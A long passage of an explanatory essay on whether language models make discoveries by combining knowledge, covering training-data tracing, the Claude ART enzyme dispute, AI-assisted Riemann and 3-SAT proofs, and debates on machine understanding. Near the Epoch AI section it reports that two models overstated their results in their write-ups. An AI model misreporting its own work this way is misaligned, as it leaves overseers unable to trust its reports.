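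A document can also influence an answer without stating the fact in it. In work presented in 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text for documents behind the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method for estimating influence was the best at finding documents that changed the model's predictions, but a keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the relevant fact. Some influential documents only made a common name or type of answer more likely. The two kinds of search agreed more closely as models became larger and trained on more text.

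Chance in training also makes outputs harder to trace. In 2025 Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues pointed out that two runs on the same documents can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the documents vary. A document might matter in one run and hardly at all in another, so they proposed estimating its effect on the range of likely outcomes instead of on a single model.

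Researchers can sometimes look for signs of recall without searching the training text. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured internal activity, including how widely attention spread over the input, on 24 sets of questions. They observed systematic differences between questions that mainly require recall and those that mainly require reasoning. But they describe the differences as patterns associated with a type of task, not as causes, and the patterns cannot show whether a particular answer came from a particular document.

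### Are claims of reasoning refutable?

Ruis and colleagues could rank the documents behind Cohere's models because they had access to the company's private training data, which most outside researchers lack. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that this lack of access leaves claims about reasoning by commercial models outside science. He relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be refutable. Without the training text, Mossel argues, nobody can tell whether a model's proof is a discovery or repeats somebody's uncredited work.

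He gives several other reasons for doubt. Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Without the whole conversation, readers cannot tell how much of a result the scientist supplied in the prompts. If scientists publish one success and leave out 99 failures, readers will overestimate the model. A user can also make a false claim of novelty by accident, after concluding that a result is new because the model reports that it found no earlier publication.

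Mossel would therefore require four things to be public before anyone credits a discovery to a model: the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and a full log of prompts and responses. He names IBM's Granite models as an exception to the usual secrecy because IBM has released the first three.

His argument is too broad if it covers every claim that models can reason. Balesni and colleagues invented facts about Russ and Hay, so no hidden document could have contained them, and GPT-4o failed to combine these facts without written steps. That experiment refuted a claim about a commercial model whose training data was closed. Researchers can also test models on random combinations of skills, as in Skill-Mix, but to argue that the combinations are new, they still have to estimate what the training text contains.

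When a test uses invented facts, the model can't recall the answer from training, but it may still recall the method. If it works out where Russ's spouse was born, its training texts may have included thousands of similar questions about real couples. A correct answer would show that the model can combine new facts by applying a familiar pattern, but not that it can devise a new one.

Mossel suggests comparing a model's performance on older and newer knowledge, a test that needs less disclosure. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems published before its training data ends and 50% of equally hard problems published later. The gap of 30 percentage points suggests that recall contributed to the older results. The model cannot have recalled the published solutions to the later problems, so it must have solved them another way, unless similar solutions already existed elsewhere. It is difficult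 to find later problems that are equally hard, and to keep the model from searching the web or receiving updates during the test.

Mossel has a stronger case when someone claims that a model made a particular discovery. A single earlier paper with the same result would still refute that claim, but when outsiders can't search the training text, their failure to find such a paper is weak evidence that the training text contained none. Open data would allow a better search but wouldn't settle every case, because researchers would still have to recognise the idea in different words and estimate whether the document had affected the output. The conversation log is the easiest of Mossel's four items to provide, because researchers can keep it themselves. They can use it to judge how much the people involved contributed, which is a separate issue.

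### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a gene-editing tool that grew out of the study of unusual repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. Claude had found another set of repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. These repeats lie next to the genes for two proteins, one of which is a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that makes DNA from an RNA template. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

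According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Scientists at Anthropic then found that a virus carrying one of these systems copied its repeats into distinct short RNA molecules when it infected bacteria. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

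Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, objected that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years, Carl Zimmer reported in The New York Times. The Irish Times also ran the story, as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that compares the public accounts, gives more details from Zimmer's story. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. His team had not published its findings but had discussed them with Claude while writing code and drafting papers. Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year, and he worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models.

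Anthropic responded that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. If this is correct, Mestre's conversations could not have affected Claude's weights, and the scientists could not have used them to guide the search. Outsiders cannot check these claims without the company's records.

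By 8 October, when CNN published Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre was putting more emphasis on the human role in the search. Recul reports that he told CNN the result was "essentially the same finding" as his own, but he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not prove that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on considerably more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implied.

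He gave more detail in an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*. Claude had been able to read his prompts and parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages. He said that the two teams had found the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins. In his view, Anthropic had given Claude a narrow biological problem and data that experts had already processed. Even if Claude had reached the result without his work, he would call it AI-assisted science.

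Anthropic's accounts of the human role differ somewhat. As Bot Mutiny points out, the announcement limits the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report describes a search "without human intervention", then a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. These accounts are compatible if Claude spotted the repeats during the search and people directed the later work, but they don't show how much the initial prompt and the choice of data narrowed the search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists and said that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in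 the field".

The match between the two findings is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. Anthropic had asked for new and interesting examples, and a long array of evenly spaced repeats is the kind of oddity that both a specialist and an agent would notice. The system was therefore more likely to be chosen than if the agents had picked 20 of the 3,500 candidates at random, which would have given it about a 0.6% chance. Mestre says that most of the genetic data behind his work came from public databases, so both teams could have found the system in similar data. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

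The repeats were also in the data the agents were reading. One agent wrote that it could see the array "by eye", so Claude did not need to remember Mestre's work to find it. But if his work was in the training data, it could have made Claude more likely to look beside that gene or to treat the repeats as important. The agent's written comments cannot rule this out, as they may not reflect its actual reasoning.

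Anthropic could test the suspicion by repeating the search, with the same prompt and data, on a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre's team first shared its findings. If several runs again singled out the system, his conversations would not be needed to explain the result. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be worse at biology.

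## Do the AI-assisted proofs of 2026 show combination producing insight?

Mestre and Anthropic disagree about who deserves credit for a discovery. Two years earlier, in 2024, no model had joined two parts of its knowledge into a discovery that specialists thought notable, even though developers had trained models on far more text than any person could read, covering nearly every subject. Swanson had needed only two groups of medical articles to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome.

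### The missing discoveries

In 2025 the essayist Gwern suggested that models lack two things people have. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn from what it works out. It also has no counterpart to the idle thinking people do on a walk, when unrelated memories come to mind together. Gwern proposed to supply the idle thinking with a loop:

1. A program picks pairs of concepts from the model's memory.
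2. The model looks for a link between them that is not obvious.
3. A second model acts as a critic and discards the links that are dull or wrong.
4. The program adds the surviving ideas to memory, where later rounds can combine them with others.

Most pairs of concepts yield nothing useful, so Gwern expected this "daydreaming" to be expensive, perhaps up to 20 times the cost of ordinary use. A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in a billion led to a notable discovery, there would be 500 such pairs, and the critic would have to recognise them among the rest. Fish oil had come 1,025th in an automatic ranking for much the same reason.

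A shortage of discoveries is weak evidence that a model cannot make them, because people overlook connections too. Millions of people looked at maps of the Atlantic without proposing that the continents had moved, and breeders selected animals for centuries before Darwin and Wallace realized that selection could also happen in nature.

Most of the notable results of 2026 came from people giving models specific problems, not from models exploring on their own. *A Discovery by Accident?* describes an early case, in which an AI proof applied number theory to a question in geometry. The proof drew on the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, which guarantees infinite towers of number systems of a certain kind. It also used a method by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna for building such towers, which mathematicians had already used for other purposes. The AI proof needed only a weaker version of that method,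 and the human authors added the stronger one when they wrote up the result. The proof's novelty lay in applying these existing ideas to this problem.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The largest case so far concerns the prime numbers. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are up to a given size, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns how far off that estimate can be. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It is the claim that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on the line of complex numbers with real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

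Each zero adds a wave to the distribution of the primes, and the wave's height grows roughly as x^β, where β is the zero's real part. For primes up to a trillion, zeros with real part 1/2 allow errors on the scale of a million. A zero with real part 0.6 would raise that to about 16 million, and the ratio between the two would keep growing as x increases.

An online guide to the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), illustrates this with a weighted sum over the primes and their powers:

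G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum covers every whole number n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. If the hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π (about 1.84). At y = 1,000,000, that allows a deviation of about 46. A single zero off the line would eventually push G(y) outside this range.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends the claim to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

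### From polynomials to primes

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic and a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows, announced a proof of both hypotheses, found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in July forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof in the 2040s, and that a week before the announcement they expected one in 2035.

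The work drew on another AI proof, released by OpenAI in early October, that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical zeros of L-functions that lie very close to 1, about as far from the line as a zero could be. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Kakaes, who wrote Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that this was the problem he had "really tried" to solve. Alpöge recognised OpenAI's argument as a weak form of one by Sergei Stepanov. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Alpöge's timeline, the proof of the generalized hypothesis came 41 days after OpenAI's result.

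Stepanov had worked with function fields, a simpler setting in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis there decades ago. Stepanov's method limits the number N of solutions to an equation. It constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution with multiplicity m, which means that each solution counts as a root m times, as 2 counts three times in (x − 2)³. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots counted in this way, so

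mN ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

If the degree is 1,000, a multiplicity of 1 allows up to 1,000 solutions, while a multiplicity of 20 allows only 50. Derivatives reveal multiplicity, because a double root of a polynomial is also a root of its derivative. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the ordinary primes.

Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas from this toy setting. One was new and made a famous result about function fields very simple. From his description, it apparently used Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves, and needed only the sign of a certain quantity. The other appears to be Stepanov's use of multiplicity.

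The pair came to theta lifts by carrying the ideas over to the primes. An automorphic form is a highly symmetric function that encodes arithmetic, and a theta lift turns one kind of automorphic form into another. In the new proof, each lift in a long chain mimics some multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge chose this suggestion as his one example from tens of similar moments, and remarked that in hindsight the length could hardly have been anything else.

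| Step | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Argument against Landau–Siegel zeros | OpenAI's model |
| Recognising it as Stepanov's argument without multiplicity | Alpöge |
| Plan to combine the two ideas, and the choice of a matching setting for whole numbers | Alpöge, working with Claude |
| Length of the chain of lifts | Claude |
| Much of the technical work on automorphic forms | Claude |
| Version that a computer can check | Alpöge and Claude |

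The division of credit comes from Alpöge's account, which he wrote within days of finishing and while employed by Claude's developer. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warned that he was paraphrasing Claude's summary of the parts he knew least about and might have garbled them. With a full log of the conversations, one of the four things Mossel asks for, outsiders could check who proposed what.

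### How the proof fits together

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* maps the argument as 14 components in four layers and summarizes it in three stages.

1. The arithmetic stage shows that certain combinations of prime sums never rise above x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε is as small as one likes. The bound holds throughout windows that run from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. If Y is 10,000, the window ends at 1,000,000.
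2. The analytic stage supposes that there is a zero with real part greater than 1/2. Such a zero would leave a trace in some window that the bound does not allow, so there are none.
3. The last stage uses a mirror symmetry of these functions. A zero with real part 0.4 would imply another with real part 0.6, and the second stage has ruled that out. Every zero must therefore lie on the line.

The second and third stages are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. The first stage uses the theta lifts, Galois representations (which record symmetries among the solutions of equations), and bounds in the style of Iwasawa theory (which studies how arithmetic changes along infinite towers of number systems). Number theorists had developed each of these subjects over decades. The newsletter writer Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in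 Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published the proof as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The code fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. He released no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The number theorist Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the checks he ran on computers at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled and were accepted by Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the final theorems depend. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others ran their own checks. The Lean community also confirmed that the formal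 theorem matches the community's standard statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which rules out the code proving something subtly different.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition passed checks by six kernels and has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

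With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide that recasts the argument for the zeta function in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two supporting estimates, and proves the estimates from theorems in the literature. It reduces the main inequality, which it does not prove, to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and shows where the Lean code supplies what is missing.

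The guide lists the published results that the Lean code uses. Alpöge and Claude could not simply cite these results, because the final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The code has to prove everything else or take it from Mathlib, Lean's public library of proved mathematics. This probably explains some of the length. It also makes the proof unusually good evidence about combination, because the code contains every existing theorem the proof relies on and shows exactly where another step uses it.

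### A map of five proofs

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used this property of Lean proofs to measure how widely they range across mathematics. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics, then assigned each file in five Lean proofs to a field, using the file's name and the names of the results in it. AI had helped find two of the proofs, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. People had found the other three, which prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

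Zador's first measure is the effective number of fields. A proof whose steps are spread evenly over four fields scores 4, and an uneven spread lowers the score. A proof with 90% of its steps in one field and 10% in another would score 1.2 by one common formula. The second measure is the share of links that cross between fields, where a link is one step using another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with 12 effective fields and 29% of its links crossing between fields.

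These figures fit Nuccio's description, but they are rough. Zador points out that he is not a mathematician and that a program did the sorting. He also had to sort the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs more crudely than the others. Five proofs are too few for a general comparison between AI and people, especially because the problems differ. A theorem about Fourier series may need fewer subjects than one about the primes.

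Length could also distort the comparison. A Lean project has to prove whatever background Mathlib lacks, so a proof might appear broader because Mathlib covers its field less completely. Scoring Sernau's 76,000-line version would test this. If it scored about the same as the original, the breadth would come from the argument and not from the excess code.

Even a perfect map would show only how widely a proof ranges across fields. A textbook can cover twelve fields without connecting them in a new way, and some of the links that Zador counts are routine, such as a number theorist's use of calculus. The specific use of theta lifts in place of multiplicity is better evidence of a new combination.

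### Was any of the mathematics new?

According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new type of mathematics. He contrasts this with what the mathematician Terence Tao expected. In October, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and predicted further progress by people and AI together around 2050. In March, he said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The date Tao predicted was far too late, but a new connection between areas may describe the proof quite well.

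It is too early to rule out that the first condition applied. Mathematicians are still working out what the proof does, and even Rubinstein's guide takes the main inequality from the code. Alpöge called one of the two starting ideas new and shocking. The chain of theta lifts, which lengthens as the sum grows, may also be useful elsewhere. In the terms of the first section, the proof certainly combines methods in a new way, and it may also contain a new concept.

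The same question is easier to examine in a result from computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and researchers have since used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

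As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI announced a proof in late October that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic then released its own. Apart from a smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O hides a constant. The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero, so no fixed c works, but it shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant and use base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The algorithm has no practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates that Anthropic's method, and a wider class of algorithms like it, cannot gain on general 3-SAT problems below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

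Anthropic's algorithm counts the solutions using a tensor network, a set of linked tables. Each condition becomes a table with a 1 for every permitted combination of values and a 0 for the forbidden one. Multiplying the matching entries for each choice of values and adding up the products gives the number of solutions. The amount of computation an algorithm needs depends heavily on the order in which it combines the tables. Anthropic's rewrites the network as a sum of networks, some added and some subtracted, and chooses a separate order for each. It then repeats this procedure within those networks.

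Signed sums are familiar from elementary counting. For example, the conditions "x or y" and "y or z" involve three true-or-false variables, which allow eight choices. Two choices break the first condition and two break the second. The choice with all three false breaks both, so it is subtracted twice and has to be added back once, leaving 8 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 5 solutions. Tensor networks are also an established tool. The new step was to give every term in the sum its own order, and to repeat this at enormous scale.

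Ryan Williams, who is working with Impagliazzo, Paturi and OpenAI to verify and study OpenAI's proof, reportedly found one piece of the AI refutations radically novel. This secondhand remark is weak evidence, but Majdoddin's paper also suggests novelty. It treats signed sums of networks as a general model of computation that includes older methods as special cases. A concept that unifies earlier methods and supports new theorems comes close to the highest of the four grades of novelty.

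The speed with which people simplified the result suggests the opposite. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, the day Computational Complexity described the refutation. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, likewise reduced the Landau–Siegel proof to three pages with the help of AI. If the arguments need so little technical machinery, the ideas they use must have been available for some time.

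An argument can be within reach without being obvious. Granville and others had spent decades on the Landau–Siegel problem with most of the same tools. Simplifying a proof is also much easier once somebody has shown that it exists and roughly where to look. People usually call it an insight when someone notices that a known tool solves a problem that experts have failed to solve with it. By that standard, several of these proofs contain insights, and according to the account of the Riemann proof, at least one of them came from Claude. Whether a proof that nobody yet grasps shows any understanding is a separate question.

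### Search and guidance

Zador compares the Riemann proof with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more deeply than a person could. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so proving one means finding a path through a vast tree of possible arguments. A model trained on the literature of every field can search more widely than any specialist.

Breadth makes the search more promising but also harder. There are more than 834 million ways to choose 12 fields from 35, even before choosing theorems. Alpöge's account describes a much more selective search than trying them all. An analogy with function fields determined which kind of object to look for, and that analogy had already worked in a simpler case.

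An experiment from October gives some idea of how much such direction helps. An unreleased Anthropic model had refuted two other standard assumptions in computer science, about how quickly a program can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero and how quickly it can find the shortest routes between all points in a network. One of the two computer scientists who wrote up the proof then recognised its approach from work done with a student years before. The student's notes on it had been untouched since March 2023. The scientist and the student had tried the approach without success on several mathematical constructions, but not on the one that worked, which was in a paper from 1982.

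The computer scientist gave two publicly available models the notes, the 1982 paper, and a 2019 paper stating a related set of conjectures, and asked them to refute the conjectures without using the internet. In a second version, the models did not get the notes.

| Material supplied | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both papers and the notes | Refutation in 20 minutes | Refutation in 27 minutes |
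| Both papers only | Failed in all three attempts | Failed in all three attempts |

One further prompt led to a faster algorithm for a problem about triangles in networks, and the two main refutations then followed from known results. After one of the failed attempts without the notes, Fable 5.1 wrote that it did not think that route could lead to a refutation.

The models could combine the right pieces once somebody supplied them, but they could not find the approach without the notes. However, each model had only one run with the notes, and the researcher already knew the answer when choosing which papers to attach. Somebody who did not know it would have had to pick the 1982 paper out of thousands. The stronger, unreleased model apparently succeeded without the notes. Better models or longer searches can therefore replace some human guidance, though in this case people had already thought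 of the approach.

The amount of guidance varied widely across the results of 2026. Torres reports that Quanta contrasted the months of expert guidance Alpöge gave Claude with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Expert direction is evidently not always necessary. The Riemann proof shows what it can add when a model has to pursue one goal through a very long argument. But nobody ran the same search without Alpöge, so we cannot say how much of the success depended on him.

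### An invention the models did not make

Mathematics suits this kind of search because a program can check exactly whether a model's formal argument works. Results outside mathematics have been less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%.

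Researchers can check this goal too, by training a model with the new method and measuring the improvement, so a clear test of success is not enough by itself. The difference may lie in the cost and quality of the feedback. Lean can check a small step without waiting for the rest of the proof, and a lemma it accepts stays true whatever the model adds later. Testing a training method requires an expensive experiment, chance affects the result, and two changes that each help may not help together. A model with a fixed budget can therefore test far fewer combinations of ideas.

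Mathematics also has an unusually complete written record. Published proofs include their assumptions and steps, so a model can learn how to use a theorem as well as its statement. Much of what AI researchers know about training may never be published, because companies keep it secret or nobody writes up the failed experiments. A model trained on the published record would then lack some of the relations it needed to combine. Epoch's result does not distinguish this explanation from one based on the cost of feedback.

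The comparison with the proofs is uneven in other ways. Epoch tested two models on one invention, whereas the famous proofs are the best results from many attempts at many problems. GPT-5.6 Sol was also well behind GPT-6 Astra at chaining facts without written steps. Two newer models did better on Epoch's task but did not fully solve it. They already knew of the human method, so their scores don't measure how well they would have invented it.

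The two original models also overstated their results in their write-ups. In Gwern's loop this would be a failure of the critic, which has to recognise a poor idea before the next round builds on it. Lean served as the critic for the Riemann proof by rejecting any step that did not follow, but the models in Epoch's test had to evaluate their own experimental results.

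## Is combination enough for understanding?

Lean can check that each step of the Riemann proof follows from earlier ones, but not whether Claude understood the steps it wrote. Whether it did depends partly on what "understand" means, and people who disagree about language models often have different meanings in mind. The example of the tides illustrates four of them.

| Sense of "understanding" | Someone who has it |
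|---|---|
| Performing well | A harbour clerk who reads the correct times of high tide from a printed table |
| Grasping how things depend on one another | A physicist who can work out that the Moon's effect on the tides would be eight times as strong at half the distance |
| Knowing what words refer to | A child who grew up by the harbour and knows what people mean by "the tide" |
| Conscious comprehension | A student who feels an explanation suddenly fall into place |

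A person can understand something in one of these senses without the others. The clerk may know no physics, the physicist may never have seen the sea, and the student's explanation may be wrong. Combination is most directly relevant to the second sense, because working out what would happen at half the distance requires using several relations together. People disagree about whether relations among words can also provide the third sense. Experiments on combination provide almost no evidence about the fourth.

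### A room, an octopus and a parrot

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back the characters the rules prescribe. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running these rules as a program would understand no more than the man does, because it too manipulates symbols only by their form.

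Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either, and perhaps the man, the rules and the notes together understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not know what any character meant. His critics doubt that the man's impression settles whether the whole process understands Chinese.

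Searle relies on what the man in the Chinese room would find if he examined his own mind, so his argument concerns conscious comprehension, including knowing what words mean. It covers every possible program, even one that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. If he is right, no amount of combination would give a program understanding in this sense. Any flaw in his argument would have little to do with transformers, and experiments on two-hop questions can't settle whether he is right.

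Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes good at predicting how one islander replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well enough, but when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

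Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because its training never connects words to the world. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys the debate that followed. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that learns language only by intercepting messages between two islanders. They claim that it could not advise an islander on fending off a bear with sticks, and that it would not know what the words refer to. The first claim depends on how much the octopus has read. The islanders' messages may never have mentioned bears or weapons, whereas a language model's training text includes survival guides, accounts of bear attacks and explanations of levers. An octopus that had learned those relations could combine them into sound advice without ever seeing a stick, but it might still not know what "bear" refers to.

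Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021, in a paper mainly about the costs and harms of ever larger models. They described a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. They argued that readers find the result coherent because people habitually look for a speaker's intention behind words.

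If "stitching" means joining fragments of sentences, the earlier experiments are evidence against the stitching claim. Llama 3 named the creator of a fictional woman's favourite programming language, and GPT-3.5 worked out from distances that City 50337 was Paris, although no sequence in the added training data contained either answer. If the word also covers joining relations and methods, stitching is the same as combination. The remaining disagreement is then about whether models do this "without reference to meaning", which repeats the octopus argument.

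### A table of every conversation

In a 1981 thought experiment about how machines produce answers, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. The machine could pass any conversation test within that length, but Block argued that all the intelligence would belong to the people who compiled the conversations, not to the machine.

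Nobody could build the complete table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence, is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

That is about 10¹⁴ entries for every atom in the observable universe.

Most of these strings are gibberish, and Block's machine needs to store only the sensible ones. The scaling law that Arora and Goyal used gives a rough estimate of how many there are. Its minimum loss is 1.61 per token, measured in natural logarithms, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have if each token were one of e^1.61, or about 5, equally likely choices. That gives about 5²⁰, or 10¹⁴, likely strings of 20 tokens, and about 10⁷⁰ of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A model with 8 billion parameters can hold roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is less than one bit for each likely 20-token string.

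A language model therefore cannot be Block's machine. Millière and Buckner reach the same conclusion, but they also describe a more careful sceptic who accepts it and holds that models succeed only on problems close to their training examples. The size calculation cannot rule out such a model, because it could contain many small tables and rules of thumb instead of one enormous table.

Block's main point also holds: two systems can give identical answers when one looks them up and the other works them out, so good answers alone don't show how a system reached them. Millière and Buckner warn against the opposite mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy, of concluding that a model only predicts tokens because training rewards it for predicting tokens. Natural selection similarly selects only for reproductive success, but it has produced eyes that can see.

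Researchers therefore have to look inside the network. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes an experiment by Charles Jin of MIT, who trained a language model on small programs that steer a simulated robot. Halfway through training, the model's programs had correct syntax but did the wrong thing. About three quarters of the way through, more than 90% of its programs worked. Jin then used a probe, a small separate program trained to read information from a network's internal vectors. The probe could recover which way the robot was facing.

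The probe might have learned to interpret the robot's commands by itself. To check, Jin changed what the commands meant. If the probe had been doing its own interpreting, it should have adapted to the new meanings, but it did not. The information about the robot had apparently come from the language model, which was tracking the robot's position and direction as the program ran.

### Meaning as a place in a web

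Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a model can learn much of what words mean from text alone. They drew on conceptual role semantics, the view that a word's meaning consists of its connections to other concepts. For example, someone understands a large part of what "aunt" means if they can infer from "Dora is Ben's aunt" that Ben is Dora's nephew and that Dora is probably the sister of one of his parents. As Millière and Buckner explain, Piantadosi and Hill also point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither refers to an obvious object in the world. People write with the connections between concepts in mind, so their text is good evidence of those connections.

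On this view, meanings consist of learned relations, and combining those relations is part of using a word correctly. This is the most direct argument that combination can be enough for understanding, but it faces several difficulties. If every connection contributes to a word's meaning, learning one new fact about aunts would slightly change the meaning of "aunt" and of every word connected to it. A network of connections also does not obviously determine when a sentence is true. Block's own 1986 version of the theory includes links from perception to concepts and from concepts to action, and a model that handles only text has neither in any straightforward form.

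Philosophers who study understanding, as distinct from meaning, often describe it in terms of connections. Wittgenstein wrote of "seeing connections", and Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm describe a grasp of how pieces of information fit together and depend on one another. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from these accounts and ask which structures inside a network could provide such a grasp. They distinguish three grades of understanding.

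A model has conceptual understanding, the lowest grade, when a single internal feature unites the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, as the Texas features did in the Dallas sentence.

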